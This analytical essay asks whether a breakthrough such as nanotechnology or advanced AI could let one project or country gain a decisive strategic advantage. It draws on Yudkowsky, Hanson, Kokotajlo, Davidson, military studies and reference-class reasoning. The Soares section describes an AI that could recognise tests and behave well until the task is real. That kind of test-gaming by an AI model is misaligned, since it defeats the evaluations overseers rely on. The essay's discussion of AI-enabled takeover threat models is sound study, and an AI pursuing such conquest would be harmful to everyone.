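Yudkowsky used a thought experiment to separate production from design. He guessed that someone who received a modern computer in 1950 could not use it to take over the world, because the computing industry depends on chip factories that did not yet exist. Someone who received a nanofactory and a library of designs might succeed. He would have enough factories, so if he failed, it would be because he could not develop and apply new products fast enough.

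He then supposed that something removed the shortage of designers as well. His example was the upload, a working copy of a human brain running on a computer. He imagined the first uploads running on computers built by nanotechnology and thinking ten thousand times as fast as people. At that speed, a lead of 50 minutes would give them 347 days of thinking time, which they could use to make themselves faster. If uploads arrived while computers were still slow, and ran at a hundredth of human speed, he thought they would give nobody any special advantage.

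Yudkowsky said he did not believe in this future in detail, but used it to argue that races become less stable as competitors depend less on outsiders for production and research. At present, a laboratory that reports a 50 per cent better battery has to wait for somebody to build a factory. If everyone could rebuild everything immediately, the same report could start a military crisis within minutes.

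The upload scenario removes the time that researchers spend thinking. A reader asked how much of research is thinking rather than running simulations and doing physical experiments, and whether faster minds would get results any sooner from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Yudkowsky's essay doesn't answer this. The answer probably differs a great deal between fields, since mathematicians hardly ever have to wait for equipment, while people testing a new engine do.

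### Hanson's objection to self-sufficient production

Yudkowsky's scenario depends on how much of the world economy the owner of a breakthrough could do without. Hanson's essay *Dreams of Autarky* argues at length that people overestimate this. Hanson granted that autarky, or economic self-sufficiency, is "not physically impossible" and that nanotechnology of the kind Drexler described is therefore possible in principle, but he doubted that people would give up the division of labour for it.

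Part of Hanson's case is psychological. Living things are largely self-sufficient, down to cells that work as independent manufacturing plants, and humans began to specialise worldwide only recently. In *Selections from my 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky"*, he suggested that people still picture the ideal community as a small tribe that supplies all its own needs. He thought the same instinct lay behind complaints that modern scholars specialise too much. This may explain why people like the idea of a self-sufficient factory, but it is not evidence against the possibility of one.

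Hanson's economic argument is stronger. *Seq Rerun Whither Manufacturing?* summarises a 2008 post in which he argued that where people make things depends on the balance between economies and diseconomies of scale, and that nanotechnology gives no general reason to expect more local production. The Seasteading Institute's *Robin Hanson on the locality assumption* quotes his complaint that "full-scale nanotechnology" makes people think of a fridge-sized machine that makes anything from a few cartridges. He thought they had generalised too far from the personal computer, and noted that computing itself was becoming less local.

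Some enthusiasts for nanotechnology have also assumed that it would rely on outside suppliers. In *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, Freitas (2006) expected a household machine to run on acetylene or propane that a utility company would pipe into the home. He mentioned more self-sufficient options, such as extracting material from waste or the air, but set them aside.

Hanson's argument is about what people would choose in order to get rich. A would-be conqueror might accept much higher costs, as Nazi Germany did for synthetic oil and rubber. It would also need to be self-sufficient only until the war ended, and could stockpile what it could not make. But buying enough chips or rare metals for a war takes time and is hard to hide, so the conqueror would still need some of the preparation that self-replication would otherwise make unnecessary.

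### How much time remains

A breakthrough that speeds up one step leaves the others as they were. Suppose preparation takes six years and production accounts for 60 per cent of it, or 3.6 years. If production became instantaneous, 2.4 years would remain for design, training, organisation, supply and political consent. More generally, if a breakthrough makes one step s times as fast, and that step took up a fraction f of the original time T, then

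remaining time = T × (1 − f + f ÷ s).

If production becomes ten times as fast, preparation falls from six years to 2.76. Making production a thousand times as fast saves only about four more months. After the first large improvement, preparation time depends almost entirely on the speed of the other steps.

The formula assumes that the steps follow one another. In practice they overlap, as when the American army trained soldiers while manufacturers tooled up to make their rifles. If three years of training had run alongside the 3.6 years of production, removing production would save only 0.6 years, because the army would still have to train its soldiers.

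A conqueror can finish before any rival makes the same breakthrough only if the remaining preparation takes less time than the conqueror's lead. If it takes longer, the leader might still be ready first, but the rival would by then have the same ability and could be preparing to use it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed how far the leader was ahead of its nearest rival in six twentieth-century technological races.

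| Technology | Lead in months | Long enough for 72 months of preparation? | Long enough for 29 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 | No | Yes |
| Fusion bomb | 36 | No | Yes |
| Launching a satellite | 4 | No | No |
| Launching a person into space | 1 | No | No |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 4 | No | No |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | 60 | No | Yes |

None of these six leads would have been long enough for six years of preparation. Removing production time reduces the total to about 29 months, which is shorter than three of the leads. To fit into a four-month lead, all the other steps would also have to go about seven times as fast. Self-replication could therefore be enough to make a long lead decisive, but a short lead would also require faster training, testing and decisions.

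Six races are a small sample, and all were between two superpowers that were watching each other closely. Most of the leads also measure the time between first successes rather than between usable forces. The table shows a four-year lead in fission bombs, but the United States needed most of that time to build up a stockpile and a bomber force.

### Whether faster progress makes short leads decisive

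Four months might be a long time if everything else were moving faster. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's forecast that AI development would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo still put the chance of a project gaining a decisive strategic advantage at 30 per cent or more, although Christiano's supporters usually took the forecast to mean that progress would be too gradual for any single project to get far enough ahead to dominate.

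Kokotajlo first asked how long a lead would have been decisive in the past. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 per cent of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had about the same advantage over the entire world in 1910. He also noted that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He concluded that a great power with a 30-year lead could have taken over the world at several points in the past three centuries.

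An advance that would normally take 30 years would take 3 years if progress went 10 times as fast, and less than four months if it went 100 times as fast. Leads of that length are common among technology companies. Kokotajlo thought a project could keep such a lead because leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research did, as long as people and institutions stayed much the same. The project could use every public idea as well as its own secret ones, so it would not have to out-invent the rest of the world. It might operate on its investors' money for about five years without selling anything that rivals could copy.

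One of his illustrations overstates the effect. He described a project whose lead narrows to six months, and equated this with a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. At the speeds he began with, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. It would match the 30-year lead he considered decisive only if progress were 60 times as fast as during the Industrial Revolution.

Readers disputed the 30-year figure. One argued that Germany, if sent back to 1910 with its 1939 forces, would have lost its foreign trade, and that Europe in 1910 could not have supplied enough fuel and steel to keep German tanks running. Kokotajlo first replied that Germany would have conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed, then conceded that the reader might be right. The objection is serious, because an advantage in technology is worth much less to an army without supplies, and the real Germany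 had to cut its arms orders in 1939 because it was short of imported metal.

Another reader pointed out that the figure came from large countries. A project's spending of a billion dollars a year is about one hundred-thousandth of the world economy, and would have to double nearly 17 times to match it. Kokotajlo replied that Cortés had started with a similarly tiny fraction of Mexico's resources. But Cortés had also recruited an army of local allies, which a project with better technology would not get automatically.

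Other critics thought that a project which kept its inventions to itself would run out of money. Rivals that sold their inventions could put the profits into research, and the faster the economy grew, the less money last year's investors would have compared with this year's. Kokotajlo largely accepted this, but suggested that a government could tax the growing economy to pay for a secret project. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this could take less time as progress sped up, but he doubted that a company could do the same.

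Kokotajlo later changed his mind because of a mistake that none of these critics had found. In January 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" is short for decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. A project with a hundred ideas that its rivals lack is a year ahead if the rivals discover a hundred ideas a year, but little more than a month ahead if they speed up to a thousand a year.

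He compared the projects to two identical cars speeding up as they join a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If 90 per cent of the leading car's acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, as public research helps every project, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in time shrinks greatly.

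Faster progress shortens both the lead a project needs and the lead it has. Kokotajlo now thought that keeping a three-year lead throughout a period of faster progress would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century. He withdrew the original argument, but still believed that the lead needed would shrink, that leads of 0.3 to 3 years were common, and that a company doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start might gain a decisive advantage.

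His calculation also assumes that the leader can turn ideas into armed force as fast as it has them. A three-year lead would be enough for the 2.4 years of preparation that remain once production is instantaneous. A lead of 0.3 years would be enough only if design, training and the rest also went eight times as fast. In the world he described, people would still do much of that work, and his argument that secrets would not leak relied on people staying slow.

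### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country could also gain a decisive advantage by growing much faster than everyone else, without fighting at all. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson considered what would happen if AI and robots replaced human labour. A country could then turn its output into more workers, which would produce more output. He modelled this with the equation

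Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If two economies start with 60 and 40 per cent of the total, they have 86 and 14 per cent by the time the larger has grown tenfold. Under ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, the split would have stayed at 60 to 40.

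Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow as a bloc. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could combine and outgrow it. Davidson concluded that the leader would need more than half of world output, alone or with allies. It would also have to survive a break with its suppliers. No country can make advanced computer chips by itself, and he imagined that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. He thought a country might accept this if its economy was about to start doubling every year or faster.

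Davidson took copying more seriously. Followers can take apart a product, learn from a published result or use the leader's AI to train their own. He also expected most of the new machines to be made outside the leading country, where most of the world's factories and workers are. He tentatively concluded that the leading country in AI could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

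Kokotajlo returned to his earlier argument in comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He wrote that if China were progressing at 100 times the normal speed, American engineers would still need about as long as usual to reverse-engineer its products. Davidson replied that AI would speed up copying as well as inventing. He had assumed that both sides had capable AI, while Kokotajlo had assumed that one side was far ahead. After they cleared this up, Davidson agreed that a follower six months behind might copy too slowly to catch up.

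They still disagreed about how fast factories could multiply. Davidson accepted that a leader would win if it got more than half of the world's useful machinery within about six months. If the rest of the world's stock stayed the same, a country that started with a quarter of the machinery would have to triple its stock in that time, doubling it about every four months. A country that started with 1 per cent would have to double its stock about every four weeks.

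Davidson thought it was hard to know whether even a three-month doubling time would come soon enough. Kokotajlo was more optimistic about speed. He put the chance that superintelligent AI could develop and build radically new manufacturing machinery in under three months at between 5 and 50 per cent, a wide range that reflects how little is known about this step. They agreed about most of the economics, and much of their remaining disagreement was over an engineering question that nobody can yet settle by measurement.

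### The slow steps in an army that uses AI

Armed forces might be unable to keep up with science if it went much faster. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI has made progress in detecting submarines ten times as fast. By 2040 the science would have reached a point that planners would otherwise expect in 2130, but the last of the twelve Columbia-class missile submarines that the United States plans to build would not yet have made its first patrol. They warn that governments have no experience of "a century of military science occurring every decade".

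Even with the knowledge in this example, someone would still have to build the new sensors, put them to sea and train crews to use them. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on armed forces depends mainly on how well those forces assimilate it. He compared them to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Many other interviewees also thought adoption would be decisive, which fits the long delays in learning to use carriers and tanks.

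AI could remove some of the human steps in preparation. The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) notes that autonomous aircraft need no pilot training and that an air force could store them for years like missiles, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*. Training would then take up less of the preparation, and production would take up more.

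Production matters even more under Lanchester's square law, which the report uses. In this model from the First World War, a force's strength equals the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. Germany's first jet fighter was about nine times as lethal as the American propeller-driven Mustang, so three times as many Mustangs would have matched it, since 3² = 9. By the same rule, a rival with ten times as many machines could cancel a breakthrough that made each machine a hundred times as effective. The law is a simplification, and it does not apply if the weaker machines cannot hit the stronger ones at all.

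Burdette and colleagues did not expect AI to make the battlefield transparent. According to ScienceBlog, they argued that even a superintelligent system cannot analyse information it doesn't have, and that the other side could use AI to run decoys and fake radio traffic. They concluded that exploiting AI would be as much an organisational task as a technical one, and that the advantage might go to whichever side managed the change best.

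The political scientist Alex Weisiger reached a similar view of the battlefield in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). He argued that AI as capable as a person across most tasks would give its owner smaller first-mover advantages than many people expect. An intelligent opponent avoids being predictable, so even a perfect strategist would sometimes lose. A better planner than Germany's in 1940 could have found the best available plan for attacking France, but that plan would still have been a gamble.

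Weisiger argues that speed has limits too. In Ukraine both sides have answered drones with jamming and simple netting, and firepower is so heavy that no machine survives for long. An army that used AI would have to replace its equipment constantly, so the rate of resupply would limit what it could do. This is a good argument about armies that depend on ordinary factories, but it would be much weaker if one side had machines that could double in number every few weeks. Weisiger's conclusion therefore depends on the same unknown as the disagreement between Davidson and Kokotajlo.

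Testing would remain slow even if a breakthrough sped up design. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the collection by Perry World House and RAND, doubts that AI could make a disarming strike on a nuclear power reliable. The operation would be extremely complex and would have to work the first time, without a real-world rehearsal. The defender could also add decoys or change its procedures without warning. Yudkowsky had noticed the same difficulty with nanotechnology, where hidden faults appear only in use. A faster designer can correct a fault sooner, but only once it has appeared.

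### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Software is the best candidate for a breakthrough with almost no production time, because its owner can copy it at once. In March 2025, Mitre told a US Senate subcommittee that advanced AI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" and give its first owner a large advantage (Mitre 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent in the field.

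A smaller jump came about a year later. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so much better at hacking that the company decided not to release it generally and instead let selected organisations use it to secure their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped to a level about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was less clear how much the model had improved the finding of flaws in practice.

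A seven-month jump is longer than three of the six leads in Bostrom's table, but it is not necessarily a lead over rivals, because Epoch AI compared the model with a trend and a rival could also have been ahead of that trend. The gain was also uneven. If finding flaws takes most of the time, a model that only exploits them faster shortens the whole job by much less than one would expect from its test scores, just as faster factories do little for an army that is waiting for soldiers.

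Anthropic used its head start to help defenders, so the case doesn't show what an aggressor could have done with the model. On 9 June, about two months after the announcement, the company released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

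## When past cases can limit a prediction about something new

Kokotajlo and Davidson could not agree on how fast factories might multiply, because nobody has built the machines involved. A forecaster can argue from precedent without settling that engineering question. On this argument, preparation for conquest took years with gunpowder, steel and aircraft, so we should expect it to take years with the next technology too. The strength of this inference depends on which past cases the forecaster counts and why preparation was slow in them.

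### Choosing the cases

A *reference class* is the set of past cases someone uses to estimate the probability of a new one. Suppose a state is about to acquire an AI system that can design weapons far faster than any rival can. A forecaster could compare this event to new weapons, bids for world domination, inventions that transformed the economy, or encounters between societies with very unequal technology. Sudden conquest has almost never followed a new weapon, but it has been more common in unequal encounters, such as the Spanish conquests in the Americas.

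An event belongs to many classes at once, and its probability can change with the class. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Many thought it was a problem only for frequentists, who define a probability as the share of cases in which something happens. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the other main theories of probability have versions of it, including the theory that a probability is a person's degree of belief. Calling a forecast a personal judgement therefore doesn't avoid the problem, because the judgement still depends on which facts the forecaster takes into account.

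Hans Reichenbach, an early writer on the reference class problem, advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This works well for life insurance, but narrower classes contain fewer cases, and the narrowest class that fits the first assembler has no other members. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, argue that statistical methods can keep the problem small for anyone who makes a great many predictions at once. An insurer can compare its predictions with thousands of deaths and correct them for the groups it misjudged. Roth and Tolbert accept that these methods cannot solve the problem for a single case, and the first sudden conquest of the world would be a single case.

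The choice of class matters even for very simple arithmetic. Suppose a historian lists 20 bids for conquest by states with new weapons and finds that none was sudden. (The number is invented.) The observed frequency is zero, but few people would conclude that sudden conquest is impossible. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a more cautious answer. It treats every underlying rate p between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start, then averages over those rates in the light of the record. After n cases without a sudden conquest, the probability for the next case is

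∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 ÷ (n + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. Twenty cases give 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent. If s of the n cases were sudden, the estimate becomes (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Other ways of counting give quite different answers.

| How the historian counts | Cases | Sudden conquests | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only bids that followed a very large technical advance | 5 | 0 | 1/7, or 14% |
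| Bids by states with new weapons | 20 | 0 | 1/22, or 4.5% |
| Every major war | 100 | 0 | 1/102, or 1% |
| Bids by holders of new weapons, with Mexico and Peru counted as sudden | 20 | 2 | 3/22, or 14% |

Laplace's rule also assumes that nothing known in advance sets the next case apart from the earlier ones. Statisticians call such cases exchangeable. A reader of Yudkowsky's essays thought that only exchangeability could justify forecasting from a reference class, and he doubted that rare and complicated events are exchangeable. He also had doubts about the alternative, which is to reason about how such events work. People who believe in sudden conquest deny that the next case is exchangeable with the earlier ones. They think the next breakthrough differs from gunpowder in a way that matters, and that the 20 cases are therefore evidence about a different kind of event.

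### When an analogy carries over

Philosophers of science have tried to say when a difference between two cases matters. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that the other planets might have life because they resemble the Earth: they circle the sun, turn on an axis and, in several cases, have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses his argument to explain a distinction the philosopher Mary Hesse drew in 1966. Reid listed resemblances between planets, but he did not show that any of them, such as having a moon, has anything to do with life on Earth.

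According to Hesse, an argument from analogy is acceptable only if the shared features cause the outcome in the known case and the new case is not known to lack any of the essential causes. For example, physicists once worked out how heat spreads by comparing it with a flowing fluid, which keeps its total quantity as it moves. The comparison lost its basis when they discovered that heat can turn into other forms of energy, regardless of how many resemblances remained.

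Paul Bartha later loosened the requirement. He asked for a clear connection, such as a cause or a mathematical proof, between the shared features and the outcome in the known case, and for some reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case. In one of his examples, a mathematician who knows that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with the same perimeter might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area. To judge this guess, the mathematician should check whether each thing the proof for rectangles relies on has a counterpart in three dimensions, rather than count the ways in which boxes resemble rectangles.

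A forecaster can treat slow preparation in the same way, with the causes of past delays in place of the steps of a proof.

| Cause of past delay | The delay carries over if | The delay does not carry over if |
|---|---|---|
| Factories needed special tools before they could make a new weapon | The new weapon also needs a new kind of factory | Its owner can copy software, or machines that build almost anything |
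| Germany had to import ore and earn the currency to pay for it | The weapon needs scarce materials from abroad | It needs only common elements or computers already in use |
| Officers needed years to learn how to use tanks and carriers | People still plan and command | Something else learns faster, and commanders trust it |
| Democratic governments waited for public support | The owner needs a legislature, taxpayers or recruits | The owner needs few people's cooperation |

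The differences between nanotechnology and a tank don't refute the precedents, and the sceptics gain little from the fact that both are weapons. A breakthrough could also remove the causes in two rows of the table and leave those in the others, in which case the precedents would still be a good guide to part of the timetable.

Hesse's condition may be too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Benjamin Franklin, who listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, such as its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metal. Metal points attracted the laboratory electricity, so in 1749 he guessed that they would attract lightning too. He guessed correctly, even though he knew of no cause connecting the twelve properties with attraction to metal points.

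Sceptics can argue as Franklin did. Gunpowder, ironclads, tanks, aircraft carriers and atomic bombs have very little in common physically, yet each took years to turn into a usable force. The delay probably has a cause common to all these cases, most obviously that people and their organisations did the work every time. This is a strong reason to expect delay from any new weapon that people design, build and operate, but a much weaker one if the new technology takes over the designing and building, as Bostrom and Feynman agreed in 1997. Franklin could also test his guess, and he called for the experiment at the end of his list.

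### Hanson and Yudkowsky on surface and depth

Yudkowsky had distrusted arguments from resemblance since he was a teenager. In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (June 2008), he compared them to the magical belief that pouring water on the ground will bring rain. A computer chip adds numbers because its designers understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would carry it out, and it would work just as well if nobody had ever made an abacus. He thought people could rely on resemblance only for "different draws from the same causal-structural generator", meaning cases produced by the same underlying process. He considered such reasoning especially unreliable when the person choosing the comparison had a motive.

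As a later reader pointed out, Yudkowsky's main example of a failed analogy now looks wrong. He wrote that building a neural network and expecting it to think was like building a computer in the shape of a little person and hoping it would get up and walk. He also thought that nobody could build an artificial intelligence without first being able to explain how its algorithm would produce intelligence. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and their makers cannot fully explain how they work. Resemblance to the brain was not enough by itself, since neural networks needed vastly more computing power and data than the early ones had before they did anything impressive. But the brain was a useful guide for researchers, and a forecaster who followed Yudkowsky's rule would have advised them to abandon the approach.

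Hanson thought Yudkowsky was dividing arguments in the wrong way. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, a post from their 2008 debate, he argued that every comparison ignores some details to emphasise others, and that people should judge it by whether it suits their purpose. For example, a hammer's length, head mass and recoil are enough to calculate how hard it hits. Its volume and mass are enough to work out the cost of carrying it, while someone who wants to hang it on a wall needs to know its colour and texture. A hammer and a mask with similar colouring are therefore superficially alike to someone packing a tool kit but deeply alike to a decorator.

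Hanson claimed that research on innovation and economic growth offered suitable abstractions for thinking about the creation of machine minds, and that in those terms it was relevantly similar to the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Yudkowsky preferred to think in terms of optimisation, by which he meant the power to steer events towards a goal. In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, he quoted Hanson's complaint that analogy and causal modelling are only two of many ways to reason with abstractions, and replied that it was no surprise if the two of them had communicated less than Hanson thought.

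Elsewhere in the debate, Yudkowsky offered a more precise test. He suspected that an argument was superficial if it extended a regularity across a change in the causes that had produced it. Chips improved at a steady rate for decades while human engineers designed them. If the designers were programs running on the chips, each improvement would speed up the next round of design, and there would be no reason to expect the old rate to continue. This test is close to Hesse's condition. It implies that a sceptic about sudden conquest who relies on how slow past preparation was has to defend the claim that the things that made it slow will stay the same.

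Hanson used history to make a radical prediction. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and that of farmers every 860 years. The industrial economy doubled every 58 years at first and now doubles about every 15. He extrapolated to a next stage in which the economy would double every week or two. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about whether the whole world would speed up together or a single project would leave everyone else behind.

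In 2010 Yudkowsky answered again in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. The *outside view* is a forecast based on the record of similar cases, and the *inside view* is one based on a model of how the case at hand works. He complained that people played "reference class tennis", each choosing the set of past cases that favoured their conclusion, and gave three examples about AI that improves itself.

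| Who proposed the class | Past cases | What they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A reader called taw | Beliefs that a new world is coming | Nothing much will happen |
| Hanson | The arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry | The world economy will grow far faster |
| Yudkowsky, to show that he could play too | The origin of life and the origin of human design | Any forecast of business as usual will look absurdly cautious |

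Whatever happens, somebody will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their past cases. Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works for students predicting when they will finish their homework, where experiments support it. Each new assignment is like another ball from a barrel that has already produced hundreds like it. Hanson had four cases, and Yudkowsky thought they differed too much from one another, and from AI, to come from the same barrel.

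Hanson replied that he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's detailed arguments and had never tried to end the conversation. He described the inside and outside views as ends of a continuum, and proposed comparing the reliability and track record of the abstractions each of them was using. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson did not usually try to halt debate, but said he had done so in one post. Yudkowsky proposed instead that they drop the labels, list the bare historical events, and see how much they could infer from these about the future one.

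Both proposals are better than arguing over which reference class is correct. Hanson is right that everyone needs abstractions. "Self-improving" is one too, and it had no track record when Yudkowsky began using it. But economists' ideas about growth earned their track record only by explaining economies in which people did the inventing. For the narrower question of how long preparation takes, it is probably most useful to ask what each step has to wait for.

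### Soares on precedent

In *How could we know that an AGI system will have good consequences?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked what could make developers at least 50 per cent confident of good consequences before they let an artificial general intelligence do something drastic enough to end the danger from other AI projects. One possible answer is that they have already run it on many similar tasks and trained out the faults. Soares called this heavy precedent, and his claim that "heavy-precedent-style justifications are doomed" is about this kind of evidence, not historical argument in general.

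He rejected that answer because he could not think of a drastic action with safe, small-scale versions to practise on. A system clever enough for the real task could probably tell when it was only playing a game, and would have a reason to behave well until the task was real. Good behaviour in a test might therefore have a different cause from good behaviour outside it, and the analogy between the two would fail in the way Hesse described.

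Soares's post says he thought precedent was doomed in large part because he expected early general AI to be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He expected this because he saw the world as "brittle" and thought that a shortage of thinking was holding back a good deal of technology, and he gave nanotechnology as an example of both. Citing his conclusion as evidence that AI could suddenly conquer the world would therefore be circular, since he started from something very close to that claim. He admitted that he could not picture a slower transition concretely, and asked readers to send him detailed stories of one.

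One reader asked for examples other than nanotechnology. Another replied that the leaders in several industries are far ahead of everyone else. SpaceX could put a ton into orbit for a tenth of the next-cheapest provider's price, and Samsung's best chips did about five times as much computing per watt as those that the Chinese firm SMIC was mass-producing. This second reader was undecided about precedent. A third thought that people communicate so poorly online that an early general AI could sabotage all of civilisation. These replies make it more plausible that a leader could open up a wide gap or do enormous damage, but they are little evidence about whether it could conquer the world, since SpaceX has had its tenfold advantage for years without being able to make any government obey it.

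### Calling a case unprecedented

If a claim of novelty were enough to set past cases aside, they could never count against any prediction, because anyone can claim that the old rules no longer apply. Hanson warned in 2008 that people nearly always justify ignoring the record by explaining why their own case is exceptional. He cited the internet companies of the late 1990s, whose investors had made the same argument.

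In *The Command of the Air* (1921), for example, the Italian general Giulio Douhet argued that aircraft had made earlier wars a poor guide to future ones. A bomber could fly over the armies and fortifications that had protected a country's cities. He expected explosives, fire and gas to break a people's will so quickly that ground armies would hardly matter. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". In 1937 British planners expected a German air offensive to kill about 600,000 people in sixty days.

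German air attacks killed about 60,000 British civilians during the Second World War, and Britain did not surrender. Allied bombers killed several hundred thousand Germans and wrecked most of the country's large cities, but Germany fought on until enemy armies had occupied most of it.

The believers in air power gave a reason for thinking their case was new. They argued that the enemy's army had made earlier wars slow, and they were right that aircraft could fly over it. But radar, which Britain began to develop in 1935, let fighters find the bombers in time, and bombed civilians were much harder to demoralise than Douhet had supposed. Anyone who argues that a breakthrough removes one bottleneck therefore also needs to explain what will hold up the attacker once that bottleneck has gone.

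The casualty forecast failed in another way. British planners assumed about 50 dead and injured for every ton of bombs, a figure they took from a small number of German raids on London in 1917 and 1918, when the city had few shelters and little practice in using them. So the most famous number in the affair came from an outside view that relied on too few cases and applied them to different conditions.

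Rejecting every claim of novelty would also have been a mistake. In early 1945, a forecaster who relied on the record of chemical explosives would have underestimated the atomic bomb by a factor of more than two thousand, while a physicist who knew about chain reactions would have been roughly right. The physicist could name the new cause, calculate its effect, and point to experiments on a smaller scale. Douhet could only name the new cause. The rest of his forecast depended on how a bombed population behaves, and he had almost no evidence about that.

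### What twenty slow cases can show

Two people can read the same history and draw opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. One believes that preparing for conquest takes years whatever the technology. The other believes that it takes years unless a technology removes the bottleneck, and that no technology has yet done so.

Bayes' rule says how far evidence should move a person between two such beliefs:

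new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence on one belief ÷ its probability on the other).

Both beliefs predict that all 20 past cases would be slow, so the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. Another hundred slow cases with the same kinds of technology would not change them either. The record can neither refute nor support the belief in removable delay, so anyone who holds that belief needs other evidence for it.

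Past cases do count against the bolder claim that major new weapons often remove the bottleneck. Suppose that, under this claim, each of the 20 cases had a 10 per cent chance of turning out sudden. The chance that none did is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. A forecaster who began with even odds between this claim and permanent delay should now give the claim a probability of only 11 per cent. The most informative cases are therefore those in which a breakthrough had a real chance of removing the delay. The American nuclear monopoly is probably the best example, while most wars in a list of 20 would provide almost no evidence.

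For the next breakthrough, let q be the probability that it removes the bottleneck. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that sudden conquest then has a 30 per cent chance, and a 1 per cent chance if the bottleneck stays. The total is

P(sudden conquest) = 0.30 × q + 0.01 × (1 − q).

The probability of sudden conquest is about 2.5 per cent if q is 5 per cent, and 15.5 per cent if q is 50 per cent. Two forecasters who disagree only about q can therefore differ by a factor of about six. The estimate of 1/22 from Laplace's rule corresponds to a q of about 12 per cent, so anyone who uses the rule is in effect assuming that value without examining the technology.

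| q | If removing the bottleneck gives a 30% chance of sudden conquest | If it gives a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 4% |
| 12% | 4.5% | 8% |
| 50% | 15.5% | 30.5% |

The 30 per cent is also disputable, since it covers both whether the holder would attack and everything that could still go wrong if it did. Doubling it nearly doubles the answer when q is high and matters less when q is low. But estimates of q vary more widely. Kokotajlo's range of 5 to 50 per cent for new manufacturing machinery in under three months is close to a range for q, except that it assumes superintelligence. It spans nearly the whole gap between a sceptic's estimate and a believer's.

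### How often technologies jump

Knowing how often technologies leap far ahead of their past trends can help estimate q. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers expanded until 2020, measures such jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 units, has been rising by 2 units a year, and reaches 800 five years later. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years instead of 5, so the jump is worth 95 years.

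The researchers examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic, and found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Of these, 39 were equal to at least a century. Many jumps came from trends so patchy that they were hard to tell from noise, and only 14 of those 39 were clearly not a plausible continuation of the earlier trend. Ten events produced these 14 jumps, which appeared in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent.

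The true frequency of large jumps is lower than 32 per cent, which the AI Impacts researchers treat as a loose upper limit because they deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to jump. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere examined 50 technologies and judged that 12 (24 per cent) had made a big jump. To compare his results with those of AI Impacts, he supposed that a third of these would pass its stricter test, which would leave 8 per cent. Both surveys cover long stretches of history, so the chance of a jump in any one year is far smaller. AI Impacts puts it at about one in a thousand for each trend. Still, Grace (2020) reported in *Discontinuous progress in history* that large jumps were more common than she had thought.

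None of these percentages can substitute for q, because a technology can far exceed earlier records on some measurement without giving its owner much more power. In 1918 the German army's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, and could hit Paris from 75 miles away. But the shells were small, the barrel wore out quickly, and the gun was too inaccurate to aim at anything smaller than a city. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable carried a short message far faster than a ship could, but it needed 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been quicker for a message of more than 1,400 words. The cable failed after about a month.

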